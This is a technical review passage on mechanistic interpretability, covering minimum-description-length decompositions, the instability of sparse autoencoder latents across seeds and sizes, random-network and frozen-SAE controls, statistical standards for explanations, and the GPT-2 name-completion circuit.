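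This gives a rule for when to stop dividing a network into parts. Splitting a part is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than the extra wiring and interpretation add. If no division shortens the network's description, the whole network is the smallest useful unit.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the first two terms with a linear classifier that has 64 inputs and four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each number in a matrix and 16 bits for each part or connection.

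| Description | Parts and connections | Numbers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour pathways that share a part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Separating the pathways gives the shortest of the three descriptions, but a shorter one exists. The animal pathway consists of two matrices in a row, and because the classifier is linear, one smaller matrix can replace both. This reduces the total to 1,136 bits. Merging parts, like splitting them, can therefore shorten the description.

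The ranking also depends on the number of bits assigned to each part or connection. If that number were 80 instead of 16, the single matrix would take 2,288 bits and the separate pathways in the table would take 2,320. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact numbers assigned in their example matter less than the direction of the comparison, but here a different number reverses the direction.

The interpretation term depends on the reader. If a component adds days of the week, a reader who knows modular arithmetic can describe it completely as "addition modulo 7". A reader without that concept might need a table with 49 entries, one for each combination of a day and a number of days to add. This reader could get a shorter description by dividing the component into seven parts, one for each starting day. The two readers would then disagree about the smallest useful unit, even though they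 are describing the same network and neither has made a mistake.

A reader who lacks the concepts used in a description could learn them first, so the lengths of two people's shortest descriptions differ by at most the length of a dictionary between their languages. That difference may be negligible for a whole language model, but the dictionary can be longer than the description of a single component. Which division of the network has the shortest description can therefore depend on the language.

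Because the interpretation term is hard to measure, Gauderis and colleagues suggest minimising the other two and hoping that the result is easier to understand. They prove that this works if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret. They expect such a code to succeed because they conjecture that most of the important behaviour of a capable system is understandable to humans, which is close to what critics of mechanistic interpretability deny. The proof doesn't require the conjecture, but it does require such a code, and whoever designs it would already have to know what people find easy to understand.

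## Whether a network has one decomposition or many

Two readers with different concepts may divide the same network differently, and even one researcher using one method for one purpose can end up with several divisions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE latents are canonical units, meaning unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They tested for completeness and atomicity, and concluded that no single dictionary size is likely to produce canonical units.

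### What small dictionaries miss

In one case of feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three narrower latents in a larger SAE. Other latents in large SAEs seemed to be new. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE didn't represent.

Leask and colleagues developed *SAE stitching* to tell these cases apart. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, then inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call the latent *novel*. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and adding the latent duplicates it, so they instead use the latent to replace its counterparts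 in the smaller SAE.

Testing every combination would take too long, so a latent was treated as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were missing from the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smallest SAE's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

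Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but this is weak evidence against canonical units. If a network had 100,000 true features, any dictionary with 768 latents would miss most of them. Canonical units are harder to reconcile with the finding that some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if they were combinations.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the directions in another SAE's dictionary. They used it to describe 49,152 directions with 2,304 *meta-latents*, using about four for each direction. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

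The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the directions. To check whether the breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

This is good evidence that latents in large SAEs share components, but it doesn't show that the latents consist only of those components. The breakdown leaves out 45% of the variance, which may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The multiple-choice test couldn't reveal this, because the four wrong answers were random latents. A latent for Max Planck would have been a harder alternative.

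It is also unclear which latents are the compounds. Peng and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, treating the latents in their largest SAE as atoms and those in smaller SAEs as "molecules" made from them. Both descriptions are algebraically valid, because if A = B + C, then B = A − C. Only the requirement to use few latents, with no negative strengths, favours one over the other.

On their account, large SAEs learn compounds when they can use too few latents at a time. The SAEs in the meta-SAE study may have had this problem, because the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest but the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. When Peng and colleagues increased both the dictionary size and the number of active latents, the latents for words starting with "ab", "ac" and so on became almost perpendicular. Their median cosine similarity fell from 0.144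 to 0.008, which leaves little shared structure for a meta-SAE to find. This result covers only one family of latents in an embedding model. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on a large GPT-2 dictionary with more active latents would be a more direct test.

### Six latents or nine

Lewis Smith's example of coloured shapes shows why training can favour compounds. If the network's three colour directions and three shape directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the vector for a blue square is blue + square, which has length √2.

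| Dictionary | Latents in total | Active for a blue square | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour and per shape | 6 | "blue" and "square", each with strength 1 | 2λ |
| One latent per combination | 9 | "blue square", with strength √2 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reproduce all nine coloured shapes exactly, so the one with nine latents has the lower loss, even though the network uses six directions. Each of the nine latents is also easy to interpret. Repeating the training wouldn't reveal the problem, because every run could learn the same nine.

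This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem for sparse features, because the theorem assumes that every pair of features occurs together, in infinitely many ratios of strength. Here, red and blue never occur together, and blue and square always have equal strength.

The nine-latent dictionary is possible only because the features have fixed strengths. If a colour could vary in strength while the shape stayed fixed, the vector for a blue square could point in infinitely many directions between "blue" and "square", and no finite list of combined latents could reproduce them all with one active at a time. If shapes could instead be red and blue at once, but every feature was still either off or fully on, a larger dictionary could include a latent for each new combination. How far a real network allows rival dictionaries may therefore depend on how freely its features vary in strength.

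### The same data with different seeds

When large and small dictionaries learn different features, a defender of canonical units can argue that the dictionary size was wrong. That argument doesn't work when SAEs that differ only in their random seeds learn different features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents each on the same neuron block of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

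Among nine SAEs trained from different random seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these "orphans" had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features that a model truly uses.

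Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match about 75% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

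About 52% of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents had little effect. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, such as a few letters within a word, 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

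### Different axes in the same space

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another SAE, but a subspace fitted to one SAE's unstable latents described another's almost as well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often learn different axes for the same region of activation space.

They showed this could happen with artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The SAEs found the 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has only two independent directions, so 20 features in it can be combined in many ways to give the same vector.

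The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The directions of the unstable latents effectively filled 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Two subspaces that large will overlap considerably whatever they represent. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on others, which is stronger evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that all unstable latents arise in this way.

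Where this explanation is right, the subspace is a better candidate for the unit than any latent in it, as with the circle that represents weekdays. The network could then have a single correct division into subspaces, even though the axes within some of them are arbitrary.

### How much is the method's fault

Stability also depends on the type of SAE, which suggests that the network isn't the only source of disagreement. The table shows some results for the same layer of GPT-2. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each token, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

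| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU SAEs agree with one another most but explain the least variance, so agreement alone is a poor reason to choose a method. Following the advice to allow more active latents may help to separate compounds, but in these results it made the TopK dictionaries less reproducible.

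An SAE can fail badly even when a correct decomposition exists. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activation vectors from known dictionaries. With 3,072 true directions, a TopK SAE's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to their matched true directions. With 12,288, the average was 0.18. Disagreement between SAEs therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a unique set of features.

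Choi and colleagues think part of the problem is the encoder, which estimates the strengths of all latents in a single step. They replaced it with a procedure that searches for the best strengths for each activation vector. This procedure recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, agreement between seeds on directions was 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE. These results suggest that some of the usual disagreement is avoidable, but they can't show that all of it is, because the artificial data had one true dictionary by design.

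The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched when the small sample had 5 million tokens, and 29% when it had 50 million. Yet even the SAE trained on the smallest sample reconstructed activations nearly as well. Two SAEs can therefore perform almost equally well on reconstruction, the usual measure, and have very few latents in common.

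More data may not eliminate the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs will converge on the same features if, among other conditions, there is only one best solution and training finds it. More data can't guarantee that there is only one best solution. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell as training continued but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

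Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can activate different latents on the same input. If four dictionary directions satisfy a + b = c + d, for example, one SAE could represent an activation vector as a + b and another could represent it as c + d. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a dictionary can allow two equally accurate encoders that use different latents. Studies that compare only directions can therefore overestimate how similar SAEs are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that often fewer than half of features stay the same across seeds, so it recommends that researchers report this stability alongside reconstruction error.

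### Thousands of explanations for one small network

These results might be due to how the SAEs were trained. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

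They first ran every possible circuit in this network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR up to the depth they considered, looking for neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate steps. To check a match, they replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity on another input and observed whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to steps that passed this test perfectly, including some for each of the two formulas.

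Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

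These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because some explanations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, some of which differ only in whether a neuron computes OR or copies its first input. The neuron's first input represents "not both" and its second represents "neither". The two descriptions would give different outputs only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which is impossible. As with the coloured shapes, more than one description fits because some combinations never occur. A network with only two binary inputs may have unusually many such combinations.

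Running a circuit by itself is also a lenient test, as VPD's six-piece circuit showed. But the 159 matches passed a stricter, causal test, so weak standards can't explain the result. Nobody knows whether real models have more explanations or fewer, because they are much larger, which should increase the number, but also perform many more tasks, which may reduce it.

Some broader facts about a network may be easier to establish than a single correct decomposition. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that many explanations can fit a network, and ask only whether two networks use the same algorithm. Their method compares the networks' internal activity without identifying the algorithm. They tested it on small transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Some of these networks sort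 the list first, while others count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting networks had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to the counting networks. A researcher might therefore be able to tell that a network sorts without knowing exactly how it does so.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Real plurality and imperfect methods both predict that SAEs will disagree, so counting matches can't distinguish them. Several other kinds of evidence could:

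- **Better training.** If SAEs disagree because training got stuck, better methods should bring them together. If there are several equally good dictionaries, the disagreement should persist even between SAEs with the lowest achievable loss.
- **New combinations.** Suppose a researcher trains SAEs without any blue squares. A dictionary with separate colours and shapes can still reconstruct a blue square perfectly. In a dictionary of combinations, the best single latent, such as "blue circle", captures only a quarter of the vector's squared length.
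- **Translation between rivals.** If rotating the axes within a subspace turns one dictionary into the other, they differ only in their choice of axes. If no such translation exists, they may be competing explanations, and interventions could decide between them.

The evidence so far suggests that changing how SAEs are trained can avoid much of the disagreement between them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one of the same size and explained nearly as much variance. But this doesn't remove the plateau at 8%, and a stable dictionary could still consist of compounds rather than minimal components.

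Decompositions of different models also overlap somewhat. Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs for Google's and Nvidia's embedding models and found about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activity correlated at 0.7 or higher. This is good evidence for a shared core, though the pairs cover only 8% of each dictionary and both SAEs were trained on the same texts.

Networks probably have a core of features that many SAEs can find, and many more whose form depends on the method. This is compatible with the finding that roughly 70% of latents persisted in larger dictionaries, but such features fall well short of being canonical units. Decomposing the weights hasn't produced canonical units either, since VPD avoids most splitting but finds different pieces in different runs.

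Whether a decomposition needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers demand atomic, unique and complete features without first explaining what the features are for. Zhang and Wang want units that make explanations meaningful to people, which requires a dictionary to be complete and free of duplicates but not unique. Existing SAEs often fall short of this standard too. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that accounted for most of the activity tended to be more redundant and harder to interpret than the rest.

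## Whether the evidence could arise without real units

Even a latent that reappears in every SAE could reflect a pattern in the text that any network would pass along, trained or not. Most claims that latents are interpretable rest on automated scores, so it matters whether latents from an untrained network could score just as well.

### How a latent gets its score

SAEs have too many latents for people to read, so researchers use language models to label them:

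1. They collect texts on which the latent is strongly active.
2. One language model, the *explainer*, reads these texts and writes a short description, such as "expressions about deadlines".
3. Another model, the *judge*, reads the description and some new texts, and predicts where the latent is active.
4. The score measures how well the predictions match the latent's real activity.

In *detection*, the judge picks out the texts that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent.

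A high score shows that the description helps predict the latent's activity on texts like those in the test, but the description can still be badly incomplete. Suppose a latent responds equally often to Socrates and to Los Angeles, but the description mentions only Socrates. On a test with 50 activating texts and 50 others, the judge would correctly classify about 25 of the activating texts and all 50 of the others, for a score of about 75%.

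Zhang and Wang use the same imaginary latent to show a worse problem with randomly chosen test texts. If the latent is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing no active tokens. In such a sample, any description of something rare gets a perfect score, because the judge always predicts "inactive".

Low scores are ambiguous too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that these scores depend on both the quality of the description and the interpretability of the latent. An interpretable latent can score badly because the explainer described it badly.

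### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of those models. A token's *embedding* is the vector that represents it when it enters the network.

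| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

The random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The researchers used fuzzing to score 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated their one-layer model from a random one.

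The noise control failed even though its layers were fully trained. In the large model, the score therefore depended mainly on whether each token had a consistent embedding, and much less on whether the layers were trained.

The latents in the random networks were mostly simple. One in a fully randomised network responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". To measure this simplicity, Heap and colleagues calculated the *entropy* of each latent's activity across tokens:

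H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the latents became more abstract, but stayed low in the randomised models. Only the trained network had latents that were active on many tokens and also scored well.

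### Why random networks have interpretable latents

Random layers can preserve structure that is already in their input. Suppose an input vector has the form x = Az from the linear representation hypothesis, with feature directions A and strengths z. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WA)z

The output is still a sum of a few directions with the same strengths as before, although the directions themselves have changed, and an SAE may be able to find them. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that non-linear layers can also make data look sparser than it was. They don't know which of these effects matters more in random transformers.

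One could reply that a random network does carry information about tokens forward, and that the SAE has correctly described this. But then the claim that networks contain interpretable components would be true before training began, which makes it almost trivial. Researchers who want to explain learned behaviour need evidence of components that training created.

The control works better when the interesting concepts can't be read from single tokens. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained on chess games, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In chess, a concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once is a relationship between several pieces, so it can't be read from any single move in the input.

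### SAEs with random parts

Another control leaves the network alone and randomises the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
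- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random. The SAE learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 were active at a time. A *probing* test measured how well the single best latent could identify a concept, such as the language of a text. An *editing* test swapped latent values between words. For example, after "Paris" is edited with values from "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The table gives the results for one type of SAE.

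| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones on the usual measures, but how large the gaps look depends on the baseline for each measure. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, so the frozen encoder keeps a little over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen decoder keeps 87%. Both figures are still high for random parts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

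The editing score averages two measures, whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so its average should be about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Fully trained SAEs on the same layer reached only 0.53, so the similar scores on that layer mostly show that the test hardly worked for any SAE.

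The soft-frozen decoder performed best overall, but its directions are only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves the directions much less room to move, and it lowered the probing accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

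To test interpretability, the judge classified 50 activating and 50 random texts for each of 200 latents. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The small gap is less surprising given that the test depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE has a trained encoder. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

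Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, trained SAEs did significantly better than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. With only three training runs per comparison, a test can easily miss a modest difference, so the nonsignificant results aren't evidence that trained and restricted SAEs perform equally well.

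Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them very common. The fourth type recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features that produced them.

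### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise produce about 500 false positives.

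*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from saliency maps, SAEs, circuit searches and *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. The paper separates four causes of unreliable results:

- **Estimation error.** Results vary with the data, the random seed or the settings, or researchers run many tests without correcting for them.
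- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch.** The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by showing that a probe can read a concept and concluding that the network computes it.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem because better estimates don't remove it. The problem in the random-network results for SAEs looks more like a mismatch between the judge's score, which measures whether a latent's activity is predictable, and the researcher's question, which is whether training produced a meaningful unit. Comparing trained networks with random ones addresses this mismatch directly.

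The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions the explanation should answer, what form it can take and how to measure its errors. One question might be what the network would output if a certain neuron were set to zero. The best explanation would have the lowest average error over these questions. Researchers would report how uncertain their estimate is, and if several explanations did equally well, they would report all of them.

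They would also run the same analysis on B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised versions matches the real network, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A researcher can randomise the whole network or only one block, depending on the claim being tested. Some of these controls need no extra training of the network.

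The paper applies this test to probes, with 100 random versions for each task:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Strong results, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | Token embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variation | The final layers are significantly better |

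In the last task, random layers reduced the variation explained to about 38%, while the trained layers did somewhat better. Pythia therefore seems to learn something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain. The other layers of BERT may still hold plenty of information about parts of speech, but the test provides no evidence that they compute it.

A defender of current methods could object that each failure calls for a better method, not a general statistical framework. The paper argues that many proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are already statistical. Its standard doesn't apply to exploratory work, where researchers are looking for hypotheses to test later.

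### Latents that carry most of the activity

Even a score that passes these controls can mislead if researchers average it over the whole dictionary. Zhang and Wang, who want units that make explanations meaningful to people, derive five criteria from that aim:

1. No two units stand for the same concept.
2. Every relevant concept has a unit.
3. Each unit stands for one concept.
4. Every unit is active on some inputs.
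5. Only a few units are active on any one input.

The first four criteria describe a one-to-one match between units and concepts. The fifth is included because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand terms. Latents such as the one for "Stark" could meet all five criteria in an untrained network, so the criteria can't replace a random control.

An ordinary average gives every latent equal weight, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang define a latent's *dominance* on an input as its share of all latent activity:

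ρᵢ = fᵢ / Σ fⱼ

Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input, and for over 30% in some SAEs. Ten latents are only 0.06% of a dictionary of 16,000, so the average score across latents would barely change if all ten were meaningless.

Zhang and Wang therefore scored latents separately by dominance. For each latent, they gave the judge a description and three texts on which the latent had low, medium and high activity, and asked it to rank the texts by activity. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The judge succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small and appeared in only 65% of the SAEs. It reached 5.9 percentage points for one type of SAE, while two other types showed no significant difference.

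The result for redundancy is clearer. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent. In one SAE, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives such as "whose" had a similarity of 0.74. Their descriptions suggest two separate concepts, and they were rarely active together, but adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its predictions.

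Zhang and Wang describe the dominant latents as contributing most to the model's computation. But dominance measures only how active a latent is in the SAE, and a very active latent could have little effect on the output.

### Texts that a latent misses

A description can also fit every text that activates a latent but fit many other texts too. Suppose a latent described as "dogs" is active on only half of all texts about dogs. The activating examples are all about dogs, and 50 random texts will usually include none about dogs, so the judge gets an almost perfect score. A safety researcher who used a similar latent to detect harmful requests could miss half of them.

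Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, but no description of the latent, and had it write ten similar texts. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it.

Of the latents tested in an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check whether the generated texts were the problem, people compared 62 that failed to activate a latent with real activating examples. They rated 79% of these generated texts as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

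Most highly rated latents therefore respond to similar texts, and about 6% have a serious problem. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They excluded latents that were rarely active or needed a longer context.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. One possible reason is *feature absorption*, in which, for example, a mathematics latent stays inactive on texts about algebra because a narrower algebra latent activates instead. The description "mathematics" would then be too broad for the first latent, even though it activates only on mathematical texts.

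### Which controls a claim should pass

When trained and random systems get the same score, the problem may be the score rather than the latents. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more in trained networks than in random ones, and using an entropy measure, they found a difference that the interpretability score had missed. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that several interpretability researchers considered the random-network results valid but partly due to the scoring procedure.

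Some scores are open to distrust for independent reasons. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checked the measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. The checks covered how much each measure varies when repeated on the same SAE, whether it agrees with the truth on artificial data, and whether it distinguishes SAEs at different stages of training. Two measures failed more than one check, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

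This defence protects the latents from refutation, but it also removes the score as evidence for them. A researcher needs a different control for each claim:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The description fits the latent | Test equal numbers of active and inactive texts, and generate new texts that resemble the active ones |
| Training the network created the latent | Repeat the analysis on random versions of the network, including one that keeps the trained embeddings |
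| Training the SAE was necessary to find the latent | Compare with SAEs that have a frozen encoder or a frozen decoder |
| The dictionary as a whole is interpretable | Score the dominant latents separately and check them for near-duplicates |
| The result doesn't depend on one training run | Repeat it with several seeds and report the spread |

Researchers should measure the gaps from the level that guessing or doing nothing would achieve, and report each measure separately. A latent could pass every test in the table without affecting the network's output, so researchers also need an intervention to show that the network uses it.

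## Whether interventions can identify the right component

To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers change the component and check whether the output changes as expected. A successful experiment is stronger evidence than a high interpretability score, but it can still point to the wrong component. Research on the most studied circuit in language models includes experiments that identified the right component and experiments that identified the wrong one.

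### Three kinds of intervention

GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, usually completes the following sentence with "Mary":

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model does this. It measured the *logit difference*, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

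A researcher can intervene on an attention head in three ways:

- **Ablation** removes the information the head contributes. Later layers may rely on the head's usual level of activity, so Wang and colleagues didn't set its output to zero. They replaced it with an average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar but not which name appears twice.
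- **Activation patching** replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence. The researcher runs the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", stores the head's output, and inserts it while the model processes the original sentence. If the model now prefers "John", the head carries information about the order of the names.
- **An interchange intervention** is the same swap, combined with a prediction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task, makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and checks whether the network gives the same answer.

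Wang and colleagues also worked backwards from the answer, using a narrower form of patching that changes only what a head sends along a chosen path, such as the direct path to the output.

### The name circuit

They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups:

| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
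| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and record where |
| Induction heads | Provide the same information, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass this information to the end of the sentence, which reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
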